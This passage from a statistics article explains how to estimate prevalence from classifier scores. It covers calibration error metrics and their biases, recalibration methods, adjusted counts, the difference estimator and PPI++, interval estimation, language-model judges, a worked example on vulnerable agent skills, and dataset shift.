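Noise, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives 1,000 labelled items scores close to 0.5, and each of ten bins holds 100 items. By chance, the observed share in each bin will typically differ from 50% by about four percentage points. ECE uses absolute differences, which can't cancel between bins, so the estimate will be about 0.04 instead of 0. It would be about 0.12 with 100 bins and 0.013 with a single bin. Reducing it to 0.01 with ten bins would take about 16,000 labels.

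In the three-group example, perfectly calibrated scores would have an estimated ECE of about 0.009 with 1,000 proportional labels. This inflation depends on the number of labels, so ECEs from datasets of different sizes are hard to compare, as Lane (2025) warns in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. The same classifier will tend to look better calibrated on the larger dataset.

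Changing the number of bins reduces one fault but worsens the other. Hanada and Futami show that if the gap changes smoothly with the score, the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of labels. If ten bins suit 1,000 labels, about 20 suit 8,000. Halving the error in the estimate then takes about eight times as many labels, compared with four times as many for the error in the average gap.

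Wrong labels add a further bias that more labels can't remove. If labellers miss 28% of positives, as some groups did in the blood-cell experiment described earlier, perfectly calibrated scores in the three-group example would have an apparent ECE of 0.28 × 0.086 = 0.024. Hanada and Futami correct for this by replacing each label with

(label − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

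Here a positive label would count as 1 / 0.72 = 1.39 and a negative one as 0, which restores the right average in each bin. The method assumes that labellers' error rates don't vary with the score among items with the same true answer. If the error rates are unknown, one can estimate them from two labellers' answers in a low-scoring and a high-scoring group, provided the labellers make independent mistakes and the groups have different prevalences.

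### Better bins, debiasing and smoothing

Equal-count bins make sure that no bin is nearly empty, but they offer no guarantee against either fault. *Debiasing* removes the noise, though only from the average of the squared gaps. For each bin, it subtracts an estimate of how large the squared gap would be by chance:

(average score − observed share)² − observed share × (1 − observed share) / (labels in the bin − 1).

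In the example with scores near 0.5, chance alone makes the squared gap in each bin about 0.0025, and the correction subtracts about the same amount. The result is zero on average, although it can be negative in a particular sample. The correction can't reveal errors that cancel within a bin.

ECE can also jump when scores barely change. Suppose half of a population is positive, and a classifier gives every negative 0.499 and every positive 0.501. Its ECE is 0.499, because items with a score of 0.499 are never positive and those with 0.501 always are. Rounding the scores to two decimals makes them all 0.50, and the ECE drops to 0. The average score is 0.5 before and after rounding, so the estimated prevalence is right in both cases.

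The *smooth calibration error* does not jump in this way. Each score gets a weight between −1 and 1, and the weights of two scores can't differ by more than the scores do. The smooth calibration error is the largest average of weight × (outcome − score) over all items that such weights can produce. In the rounding example, it is only 0.0005 before rounding.

Without the restriction on neighbouring weights, the largest average would be the ECE. Giving every score the same weight, 1 or −1, produces the size of the prevalence error. Therefore

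size of prevalence error ≤ smooth calibration error ≤ ECE.

For scores of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.96, the three quantities are 0, 0.0076 and 0.016. Fujisawa and Futami also cite a theorem that bounds how much a smooth adjustment of the scores could reduce the Brier score. The largest possible reduction is at least the square of the smooth error and at most twice the smooth error.

A closely related measure, the *distance to calibration*, is the smallest average change in the scores that would make them perfectly calibrated. It is also an upper bound on the prevalence error, because perfectly calibrated scores average to the prevalence, and changing the scores by 0.01 on average can't move their mean by more than 0.01.

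SmoothECE differs from the smooth calibration error, despite the similar name. It averages the gaps between score and outcome across items with similar scores, and the range of scores it averages over is set automatically. This avoids bins, but noise can still inflate the result.

### Estimating ECE from the direction of the error

Berta and colleagues' estimator, V-ECE, avoids the upward bias by using some labels to guess the direction of each error and others to measure it:

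1. Divide the labelled items into five parts and fit a correction of the scores on four of them.
2. For each item in the fifth part, note whether the correction raises or lowers its score.
3. If it raises the score, record outcome − score. If it lowers the score, record score − outcome.
4. Repeat for the other parts and average all the recorded values.

If every direction is right, the average is an unbiased estimate of ECE. Each wrong direction subtracts a gap that should have been added, so the estimate is never too high on average. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the recorded values average zero whatever the directions. With scores of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.96, V-ECE would be about 0.016 if the correction raised the low group and lowered the high group. If the low group happened to contain too few positives and the correction lowered both groups, the two parts would cancel and V-ECE would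 be about 0.

Even a crude correction works because the size of the correction doesn't matter. The default version of V-ECE builds its correction from many small decision trees, but a simple curve with three parameters was slightly more accurate for the ordinary ECE of two-class problems.

To compare estimators, Berta and colleagues needed classifiers whose true ECE was known. They took 176 real two-class classifiers, learned a detailed calibration curve for each, and drew new labels from that curve, which made it the true curve by construction. Most of the classifiers were well calibrated, with a median ECE of 0.012, and the estimators used between about 950 and 9,600 labels.

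| Estimator | Typical estimate divided by true ECE |
|---|---:|
| V-ECE | 0.84 |
| 15 equal-count bins | 1.21 |
| 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 |
| SmoothECE | 1.43 |

Equal-count bins were the most accurate of the older methods for ordinary ECE. Debiasing did well for the squared version, with a typical ratio of 0.97, while V-ECE estimates were typically less than half the squared error. The comparison is a little unfair to SmoothECE because it is designed to track the distance to calibration, not ECE.

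V-ECE was also worse than SmoothECE and several other older methods at ranking each dataset's eight classifiers by calibration. Noise inflates the estimates for all eight, so it affects their order less than their size. The biased estimators may therefore be adequate for choosing a classifier, even when their values are too high to take literally.

A more basic limitation of V-ECE for estimating prevalence is that it tends to underestimate calibration error. It can show that a classifier is miscalibrated, but the prevalence error may be larger than V-ECE.

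### Estimating ECE from neighbouring items

Chatterjee and Barber's estimator, *rankECE*, also avoids bins. It sorts the labelled items by score, multiplies each item's gap between outcome and score by the next item's gap, and averages the products:

rankECE = (1 / n) × sum of (outcome − score) × (next outcome − next score).

Two items next to each other in score order have almost the same score but independent outcomes. If the scores in that region are right, the product of the two items' differences between outcome and score is zero on average. If the scores are off by 0.1 in either direction, the product averages 0.01. The average of these products over neighbouring pairs estimates the average squared gap between the score and the true rate, and its expected value is never above the truth. As long as the gap does not swing up and down too often as the score rises, the shortfall shrinks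 in proportion to the number of labels.

In simulations with smooth, spiky and rapidly oscillating calibration curves, rankECE was closer to the true value on average than the binned versions. Using ten bins missed much of the error when the curve oscillated, and using one bin per 20 labels overestimated it even in large samples. Chatterjee and Barber also tested four language models that judge whether Amazon reviews are positive. They drew samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews and compared the results with a debiased estimate from 50,000. Again, rankECE was closest on average, while the best number of bins varied by model.

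These results are averages over 100 repetitions, so they show bias more clearly than scatter, which can be large. For the calibrated classifier with 1,000 scores near 0.5, Chatterjee and Barber's formula gives rankECE a standard error of 0.008 around the correct value of 0. The squared estimate from ten equal-count bins is too high by 0.0025 on average, but it varies by only about 0.001. With a single sample, the binned estimate would therefore usually be closer to the truth, despite its bias.

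### Why no estimator is reliable in every case

No method can estimate ECE reliably without assumptions about the shape of the calibration curve. Chatterjee and Barber adapt a theorem that makes this precise for the squared version. If a classifier can give any score in some range around 0.5, then every estimator has an average error of at least 0.125 in some population, however many labels it uses. The true rate could jump up and down between the scores in the sample, and no estimator could detect this from the labels.

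Berta and colleagues show that the difficulty remains even in the simplest case. If a classifier gives every item a score of 0.5, its ECE is |prevalence − 0.5|. No estimator of this quantity is unbiased for every prevalence, because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero. Without the absolute value, the share of positives in a random sample of any size, minus 0.5, is an unbiased estimate.

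The main statistical argument for looking at the signed average gap first is that it measures the quantity that determines the prevalence error, without requiring bins, smoothing or any assumption about the shape of the calibration curve.

### Small values when positives are rare

Like the Brier score, ECE can be tiny when the estimated prevalence is very wrong. At a prevalence of 0.1%, scoring every item 0 gives an ECE of 0.001, and so does scoring every item 0.002. A classifier whose scores are all too low can't have an ECE larger than the prevalence. Lane gives the example of scores around 0.001 for items with a true rate of 0.01. The ECE is only 0.009, but the estimated prevalence is a tenth of the true value.

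Chance also affects the ECE estimate more, relative to prevalence, when prevalence is low. With 1,000 labels and a prevalence of 0.1%, the estimated ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier that gives every item 0.001 would average about 0.0007, or roughly 70% of the prevalence. If the sample contained no positives, the estimate would be 0.001.

*MIRROR* (2026) shows how misleading this can be. An image classifier for detecting abnormalities in medical scans had an ECE of 0.018 and an average Brier score of 0.045. These scores look strong, but most of the abnormalities appeared in fewer than 5% of images, and always predicting each one's prevalence would have given a Brier score only 0.0019 worse. With an ECE of 0.018, the estimated prevalence of an abnormality present in 5% of images could be off by up to 36% of its true value, and the relative error could be larger for rarer abnormalities.

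*MIRROR* recommends comparing such figures with those of a constant forecast. This works for the Brier score but not for ECE, because always forecasting the true prevalence gives an ECE of 0, which no classifier can beat. Dividing the ECE by the prevalence is more useful, because it gives a ceiling on the relative error. For the scores of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.96, the ceiling is 0.016 / 0.086, or 19%. For the classifier that detected human values in texts, the ceiling was about 40% and the actual error was 14%.

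### What to report first

A report should give the average score minus the observed share of positives, with its sign and an interval, before it gives ECE or the Brier score. Dividing this gap by the observed share makes it easier to interpret when positives are rare. By this measure, the estimate from the distorted scores is 135% too high.

The size of the average gap equals the ECE with a single bin. Lane calls a squared version of this measure crude because errors in different parts of the calibration curve can cancel. That criticism is fair if the aim is to judge individual scores. But these errors also cancel in the total, so a measure that ignored the cancellation would overstate the total's error.

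ECE is worth reporting second, as a warning about errors that cancel in this population but might not in another. The report should identify it as the positive-class version and give the type and number of bins and the number of labels. *Calibration without Ground Truth* reports results with equal-width bins, equal-count bins and SmoothECE, which lets readers see how much depends on the method. It also gives intervals, some of them from the bootstrap. Bootstrap intervals for a binned ECE need care, though, because resampling adds noise to an estimate that noise has already inflated.

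A simulation can show how much of an ECE could be due to chance. It keeps the scores, draws a new outcome for each item with a probability equal to its score, and calculates the ECE of the simulated outcomes. Repeating this many times gives the range to expect from a perfectly calibrated classifier. With 1,000 proportional labels and scores of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.96, the simulated ECE would average about 0.007, while the real labels would typically give about 0.02. The average signed gap would be close to zero, so the estimate of 8.6% could still be used for this population, but the difference in ECE would be a reason to correct the scores before using them on a different mix of items.

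## Correcting the scores and computing the estimate with its interval

*Recalibration* corrects miscalibration with the same hold-out labels used to detect it. It fits a function that converts each old score into a new one, then applies that function to every item in the population. The methods differ mainly in how flexible the function is. A more flexible function can correct more kinds of error, but it needs more labels.

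### Recalibration methods

An *intercept-only shift* adds the calibration intercept to the log odds of every score, so that the corrected scores in the hold-out sample sum to the number of positives.

*Platt scaling* also adjusts the slope. For scores that are already probabilities, *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) applies logistic regression to their log odds, which fits the same line that gives the calibration slope.

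*Temperature scaling* divides the log odds by a single number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves every score away from it.

Histogram binning replaces each score with the observed share of positives in its bin. Isotonic regression does the same, but fits the bin boundaries to the data.

The table shows how each method would change the distorted scores of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.95 if there were enough labels to make sampling error negligible. The true rates at these scores are 2%, 20% and 80%.

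| Method | Corrected scores | Average score |
|---|---|---:|
| None | 0.10, 0.50, 0.95 | 20.25% |
| Intercept-only shift | 0.024, 0.179, 0.805 | 8.6% |
| Platt scaling | 0.022, 0.181, 0.825 | 8.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.036, 0.500, 0.988 | 15.3% |
| Isotonic regression or binning | 0.020, 0.200, 0.800 | 8.6% |

Temperature scaling fails because it cannot change the middle group's score of 0.50, which has log odds of 0, and 0 divided by any temperature is still 0. The method works well when the only problem is that scores are too extreme. The overfitted scores from the calibration curve section, 0.0004, 0.059 and 0.941, have exactly twice the correct log odds, so a temperature of 2 corrects them. But temperature scaling has no intercept, so it cannot correct a wrong one, and that is the error that distorts a prevalence estimate most.

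Platt scaling gets the total right even when its scores for individual groups are wrong. It would turn scores of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.50 into about 0.015, 0.31 and 0.54, which average 8.6% but are still far from the true rates in the middle and high groups, because no straight line in log odds fits all three. Isotonic regression would fix these scores, because it can correct any distortion that keeps the items in order. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that it overfits more easily. It can also give a group a score of exactly 0 or 1. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) found that this made isotonic regression perform very badly on log loss, which becomes infinite when an event given a probability of 0 happens. A false zero doesn't harm the total for the same population, because the fit still matches the number of positives in the sample, but it can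 do a lot of harm if the mix of items changes.

### How many labels recalibration needs

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) estimates how many labelled items different recalibration methods need, based on one model that chooses between options. Temperature scaling was close to its best with 10 labelled items per group of decisions. Platt scaling did better from about 40 items, with a calibration error of 0.046 compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling. Binning and isotonic regression needed even more items. The paper calls these numbers order-of-magnitude guides and recommends starting with temperature scaling.

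That is sensible advice for judging how far to trust single answers, but for prevalence I would start with the intercept, which also takes only one fitted number. Results from another benchmark support this. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested corrections on five models that predict which telecom customers will leave. Isotonic regression was best for four of the five. Platt scaling halved the calibration error of the two worst models but slightly harmed one that was already well calibrated. Temperature scaling failed on models trained with extra weight on the rarer class. The paper attributes this to scores that bunch at both ends of the scale. Extra weight also shifts all the scores upwards, as it probably did in Hu and colleagues' models for respiratory infections, and temperature scaling cannot reverse that shift.

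More flexible corrections barely improve the prevalence estimate. With 1,000 random labels in the three-group example, the average corrected score has a standard error of about 0.69 percentage points, whether the correction shifts only the intercept or estimates a separate share for each group. With 100 labels, about nine of which would be positive, the standard error is about 2.2 points for both methods. Flexibility matters more for subgroup estimates and for later use on a different mix of items.

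### Scores from language models

Many teams now classify text with a large language model, and they commonly get a score from it in one of two ways. They ask the model to state a probability in its answer, or they read the probability it assigns to the answer's first token (a word or symbol). For the second method, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps only the tokens that stand for possible answers and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If "yes" has a probability of 0.30, "no" has 0.50, and irrelevant tokens have the rest, the score for "yes" is 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375.

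Neither kind of score is reliably calibrated. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, tested Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, on four tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews and sorting questions by topic. The average ECE was 0.235 for stated probabilities and 0.283 for token probabilities. Replacing the model's confidence with random numbers gave an ECE of 0.223. These are top-label errors, and three of the tasks had more than two classes, so they don't translate directly into prevalence errors, but they are large enough to rule out averaging such scores without checking them first. Newer models may do better.

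Studies disagree about whether stated probabilities or token probabilities are better scores. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found similar calibration errors for both, though stated probabilities were often slightly better calibrated and token probabilities were usually higher. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers, usually do worse when they state a probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) showed that the better score can depend on how researchers measure confidence, even for the same answers. A team therefore has to test its own model and prompt, and retest after changing either.

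Stated probabilities also bunch on a few round numbers. On the film reviews, Qwen3-32B used only eight different values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. Each stated value can therefore be its own bin, but recalibration cannot separate the items within the 95% group. To get finer scores, Merdjanovska and colleagues average over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. This produced at least 630 different values on every task and slightly better ranking, but the ECE barely changed, at 0.234, so the finer scores still need recalibration.

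If a model answers "no" with 95% confidence, the item's score is 0.05, not 0.95. Platt scaling uses log odds, which are infinite for a stated probability of 0% or 100%, so these values must first be replaced, for example with 0.5% and 99.5%.

### Correcting a count

Averaging the corrected scores gives an estimate of prevalence. If the classifier gives only yes-or-no answers, the alternative is to correct the count. Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence in the earlier formula for the share of items flagged gives

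share flagged = false positive rate + prevalence × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides and dividing by the difference between the two rates gives the adjusted count, or Rogan-Gladen estimator:

prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

In the three-group example, a threshold of 0.5 flags 5% of items, and the estimate is (0.050 − 0.011) / (0.465 − 0.011) = 8.6%. For the solar panels, it is (0.125 − 0.03) / (0.98 − 0.03) = 10%, which is also correct.

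The denominator, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags positives and negatives equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a large J. Suppose 90% of an AI system's answers are correct, and a checker accepts 98% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The checker is right 90% of the time, but its J is only 0.18, so a one-point error in the share it accepts becomes a 5.6-point error in the estimate.

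### The difference estimator

The difference estimator corrects the average score instead of the individual scores:

estimate = average score in the population + average of (outcome − score) in the labelled sample.

For the distorted scores, the first term is 20.25% and the second is −11.65 points on average, which gives 8.6%. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives a one-line proof that this works. If the labelled items are a random sample of the population, their average score equals the population's, apart from chance, so these averages cancel and leave the average outcome, which is the prevalence.

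This argument does not require the scores to be calibrated. Even if they were far too high or unrelated to the outcome, the estimate would still be unbiased, because the random labelled sample from the target population removes the bias. Calibration is essential when the average score is used as the estimate without this correction.

The method comes from survey statistics, where *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) traces it to 1976. Machine learning researchers call it *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), a name that dates from 2023. The title of *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) states the connection.

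If some items were more likely than others to be selected for labelling, each labelled item needs a weight, as in any survey. The scores must also not depend on the labels used to correct them, so a team that fits a flexible recalibration to those same labels should use cross-fitting.

After an intercept-only shift or Platt scaling fitted on a random sample, the difference estimator equals the average corrected score. Both corrections make the corrected scores in that sample add up to its number of positives, so the estimator's adjustment term, the sample average of outcome minus corrected score, is exactly zero.

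### Discrimination decides the precision

If the classifier has scored the whole population, the only uncertainty in the difference estimator comes from the labelled sample:

standard error = standard deviation of (outcome − score) / √(number of labels).

The Brier score is the average of the same differences squared, so their variance is the Brier score minus the squared gap between average score and prevalence. For the distorted scores, this is 0.0674 − 0.1165² = 0.0539, and 1,000 labels give a standard error of 0.73 percentage points. The calibrated scores have no gap and a Brier score of 0.0477, so their standard error is 0.69 points. Using the labels alone gives a standard error of 0.89 points.

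Most of the miscalibration in the distorted scores therefore does not increase the standard error, because it is a constant gap that the correction removes. After the correction, the standard error depends mainly on how well the scores separate positives from negatives. A constant score of 0.086 is perfectly calibrated, but it gives a standard error of 0.89 points, the same as the labels alone. Without a classifier, it would take about 1,650 labels instead of 1,000 to match the standard error from the calibrated scores, and about 1,460 to match that from the distorted scores.

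These figures treat the population as very large. With only 10,000 items, labelling 1,000 of them reduces all the standard errors by about 5%, which is why the earlier table of sampling designs has 0.84 for a simple random sample. That table also has 0.66 for proportional allocation, and the calibrated scores give the same figure here after the 5% reduction. Dividing the sample by score and correcting the estimate by score use the same information, so doing both would gain nothing more in this example.

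Bad scores can make the difference estimator less precise than the labels alone. If a classifier gave items 0 or 1 by the toss of a coin, the standard error would double to 1.8 points. *PPI++*, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, avoids this by choosing how much weight to give the scores:

estimate = share of positives in the sample + λ × (average score in the population − average score in the sample).

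With λ = 1, this is the difference estimator, and with λ = 0 it ignores the scores. The best λ for a large population is the slope of a straight line that predicts the outcome from the score. This slope is 1 for calibrated scores, 0.75 for the distorted ones and 0 for the coin tosses.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when the adjusted count's error rates come from the same random sample, it is equivalent to using the same formula with flags in place of scores and λ set to 1 / J. In the three-group example, 1 / J is 2.2, while the best λ for the flags is 0.75, so the adjusted count overcorrects for chance differences in the sample. Suppose a sample of 1,000 happens to contain 60 items from the high group instead of 50 and is otherwise typical. About 9.4% of its labels will be positive. The best λ brings the estimate back to 8.6%, but the adjusted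 count lowers it to 7.4%.

| Estimate from 1,000 random labels | Standard error |
|---|---:|
| Labels alone | 0.89 points |
| Adjusted count, flags above 0.5 | 1.23 points |
| Difference estimator, flags above 0.5 | 0.74 points |
| Difference estimator, distorted scores | 0.73 points |
| PPI++, distorted scores | 0.71 points |
| Difference estimator, calibrated scores | 0.69 points |

The adjusted count does worse here than not using the classifier at all. But it can reuse error rates from a population with a different prevalence, which the other estimators in the table can't do.

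### Intervals that include the correction

The uncertainty in the estimate comes from the correction, which would have been different with another labelled sample. Treating the correction as exact is a common mistake. Once a classifier has scored all 10,000 items, their average corrected score has no sampling error, so this mistake would give an interval of zero width.

For the difference estimator, the standard error above already covers this. With the distorted scores and 1,000 labels, a 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × 0.73, or 1.4 points. If the scores cover only a random sample of the population, the estimate's variance has an additional term equal to the variance of the scores divided by the number of scored items.

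The adjusted count needs the *delta method*. This works out how much the estimate would change if each input changed slightly, multiplies the square of that rate by the input's variance, and adds the results. A small rise in the share flagged raises the estimate by 1 / J times as much. A rise in the false positive rate lowers it by (1 − prevalence) / J times as much, and a rise in the true positive rate lowers it by prevalence / J times as much. Writing T and F for the true and false positive rates, the variance is therefore

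The variance of the corrected prevalence estimate is approximately [variance of share flagged + (1 − prevalence)² × F(1 − F) / (labelled negatives) + prevalence² × T(1 − T) / (labelled positives)] / J², where T is the true positive rate, F is the false positive rate, and J = T − F.

In the three-group example, uncertainty about the false positive rate contributes 0.69 points. Uncertainty about the true positive rate contributes 1.02 points, because the sample has only about 86 positives from which to estimate it. The two combine to 1.23 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds small adjustments for limited samples, such as counting one extra success and one extra failure when estimating each error rate.

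The bootstrap is more work for the computer but doesn't need a new formula for each method:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the labelled items, with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all.
2. Repeat the whole correction on the new sample, including any recalibration.
3. Calculate the estimate for the population. If the scored items are themselves a sample, resample them as well.
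4. Do this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the estimates.

People often leave out the second step. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) included it in *AuAu*, which measured how often language models agree with authoritarian statements. Three other models judged the free-text answers, and an answer counted as authoritarian only if all three agreed. The researchers then resampled the human labels used to measure the judges' errors. For the Russian model GigaChat, the adjusted estimate was 79%, with an interval from 52% to 100%. Ignoring the judges' errors would have produced a much narrower, incorrect interval.

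A Bayesian model can also combine both sources of uncertainty. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch, 2025) divides the scores into bins and jointly estimates the distribution of positives across the bins, the distribution of negatives, and the mixture of the two that best fits the unlabelled items. In simulations with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.96, the method's advantage over existing ones grew with the classifier's discrimination.

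### What studies of language-model judges found

Much of the recent work on these estimators concerns *language-model judges*, models that grade the answers of other AI systems. Here, prevalence usually means the share of answers that are correct or the share of comparisons that one system wins. Developers often report the judge's raw count.

Lee and colleagues recommend the adjusted count. In simulations with a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, intervals around the raw count almost never contained the true value, while intervals around the adjusted count contained it about 95% of the time. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous systems and vote for the better one. The adjusted intervals contained the true win rates of six systems in 95% to 99% of trials.

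But they also asked whether the judge was worth using, since the correction needs human labels anyway. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested made the estimate more precise than the same number of human labels alone. By their formula, if half of all answers are correct and the judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong ones, it has to be right more than 85% of the time to improve on the labels alone. At a prevalence of 8.6%, that rises to about 94%. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, a judge did make the estimate more precise.

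Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, the difference estimator has a smaller variance than the adjusted count unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that, for yes-or-no judgements, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any estimator can be without further assumptions. In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, intervals from the adjusted count were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

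They then estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models on Chatbot Arena, using human votes for a random tenth of the comparisons.

| Estimator | Average width of 90% interval |
|---|---:|
| PPI++ and equally efficient methods | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| Difference estimator | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Adjusted count | 0.76 to 0.96 |

An interval of 0.76 is too wide to tell us much about a win rate. Even in the best result, most of the precision comes from the human votes. A tenth of the comparisons is 41 to 49 votes, and the usual formula for a proportion gives an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide from those votes alone. PPI++ protected the estimate from bad judges, but their values of J, between 0.14 and 0.46, were too low for them to add much.

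Fiedler tested what happens when a team measures a judge's errors on one system and reuses them for another to save labels. The test used biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. One judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. With shared error rates, the adjusted count put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points behind. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 15 points was too high, and its interval, from 6 to 24, narrowly excluded the true difference. An unbiased estimator can still be far off in a particular sample. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, with an interval, and making weaker claims when J is low.

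### A worked correction: agent skills with vulnerabilities

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, estimated how many "skills" for AI agents have security vulnerabilities. A skill is a package of instructions and code that an agent can load to do a particular task. Their scanner flagged 26.1% of 31,132 skills from two online marketplaces. To measure its errors, two security researchers examined 200 skills by hand. The scanner had caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones, or 82.5%, and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 137, or 5.8%. The adjusted count is

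(0.261 − 0.058) / (0.825 − 0.058) = 26.5%.

The correction is tiny because the scanner's false positives and false negatives nearly cancel, not because it makes few mistakes. By the formula from the section on counting, errors at these rates cancel at a prevalence of 25%, and the true prevalence is close to that. In a marketplace where only 5% of skills were vulnerable, the same scanner would flag 9.7%.

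The paper gives a 95% interval of 23.1% to 30.2%, which appears to be too narrow. Applying the delta method to the published counts gives about 21% to 31%. Nearly all of that width comes from the 200 manual checks rather than the 31,132 scans.

The same counts give a difference estimate of 27.6%, with an interval of about 23% to 32%. The scanner flagged 60 of the 200 sampled skills and 63 were vulnerable, so the correction is +1.5 points. The interval is slightly narrower than the adjusted count's, but a careful version would weight the sample because it took equal numbers from two marketplaces of unequal size. The definition of a vulnerability matters about as much as the choice of estimator. Excluding skills for security testing, which contain dangerous code on purpose, lowers the flagged share to 24.8%.

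### Choosing between a better ranker and a better calibrated model

Suppose a team can use either the distorted classifier or a second one that scores items in the low group 0.02 and items in the middle and high groups 0.35, the true rate across the 2,000 items in those two groups. The second classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.836, compared with 0.864 for the distorted classifier.

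Without labels from the population, the second classifier is the better choice, provided there is good reason to believe it is calibrated there. Its average score is 8.6%, compared with 20.25% for the other. With 1,000 randomly sampled labels, the distorted classifier is better, because it gives the difference estimator a standard error of 0.73 points, or 0.69 after recalibration, compared with 0.78 for the calibrated one.

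Recalibration can change the values of the scores but can't add information. An intercept-only shift, temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope all keep the items in the same order, so the AUC stays the same. Isotonic regression can merge neighbouring scores but not reorder them. All of these methods except temperature scaling can bring scores of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.95 close to the true rates, but none can find the 500 high-risk items among 2,000 that all have a score of 0.35. That would take a better model or more information about each item.

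A good way to choose between the candidates is to recalibrate each one by cross-fitting on the same labels and compare their Brier scores. The standard error of the estimate is the square root of the recalibrated Brier score divided by the square root of the number of labels, so the candidate with the lowest score will give the narrowest interval. AUC is less suited to this choice because it gives equal weight to every pair of positive and negative items, wherever they are on the scale.

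## Using the classifier on a population that differs from the hold-out sample

The difference estimator is unbiased only if its labels come from the population whose prevalence we want to estimate, and such labels are often unavailable. A team may want a new estimate every week but be able to afford labeling comments only once, or a hospital may use a model that was validated on another hospital's patients. The labels then come from a *source population*, while the estimate is for a *target population* for which we have only the classifier's scores.

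*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) points out that if the two populations were alike, the share of positives among the source labels would already be a good estimate for the target. The classifier is useful because the populations may differ, and which estimator to use depends on what has stayed the same between them.

### Two kinds of change

Under *covariate shift*, the mix of items changes, but the chance that an item with given covariates (the features the classifier sees) is positive stays the same. For example, a news site might attract more comments about politics, which are more often toxic, while readers judge any particular comment as they did before.

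Under *label shift*, the prevalence changes, but the distribution of features within each class stays the same. In a flu epidemic, for example, more people have flu, but those who have it show the usual symptoms.

In symbols, covariate shift changes P(features) and leaves P(label | features) alone, while label shift changes P(label) and leaves P(features | label) alone.

The section on expected calibration error included a case of covariate shift. The three groups made up 50%, 30% and 20% of the items, and the prevalence and the average calibrated score were both 23%.

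As an example of label shift, suppose the prevalence rises to 30%. The 3,000 positives fall into the groups in the same proportions as the original 860, and the 7,000 negatives in the same proportions as the original 9,140.

| Group | Positives | Negatives | Items | Score | New true rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 558 | 6,004 | 6,562 | 0.02 | 8.5% |
| Middle | 1,047 | 919 | 1,966 | 0.20 | 53% |
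| High | 1,395 | 77 | 1,472 | 0.80 | 95% |

The scores are now too low in every group, although neither the classifier nor the look of the items has changed. An item in the middle group is more likely to be positive because positives are more common. This is why Forman rejected averaging the scores. They add up to 131 + 393 + 1,178 = 1,702, so their average is 17.0%, little more than half the true prevalence.

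The adjusted count does recover the correct prevalence, because the true and false positive rates are the same as in the source. A threshold of 0.5 flags 14.7% of the items, so the adjusted estimate is (0.147 − 0.011) / (0.465 − 0.011) = 30%.

| Estimate for the target | Covariate shift, true prevalence 23% | Label shift, true prevalence 30% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of positives in the source | 8.6% | 8.6% |
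| Average of calibrated scores | 23.0% | 17.0% |
| Adjusted count, flags above 0.5 | 41.6% | 30.0% |
| Expectation-maximisation (described below) | 51% | 30.0% |

Methods designed for label shift fail badly under covariate shift. The adjusted count assumes that the threshold still catches only 46.5% of positives, but the threshold now catches 70%. When the flagged share rises to 20%, the adjusted count therefore overestimates how many positives fall below the threshold.

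A population can undergo both changes at once. It can also undergo *concept shift*, in which the same item becomes more or less likely to count as positive, for example because a word turns into an insult or labellers become stricter. Detecting and correcting for this requires new labels, because the classifier still gives the item the same score.

### Averaging needs a stable calibration curve

Under covariate shift, items with the same features are positive as often in the new population as in the hold-out sample. Estimating prevalence by averaging scores relies on this also being true of items with the same score. But as Wu and Resnick explain in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, items with different features can share a score. If the mix of those items changes, the share that is positive can change too.

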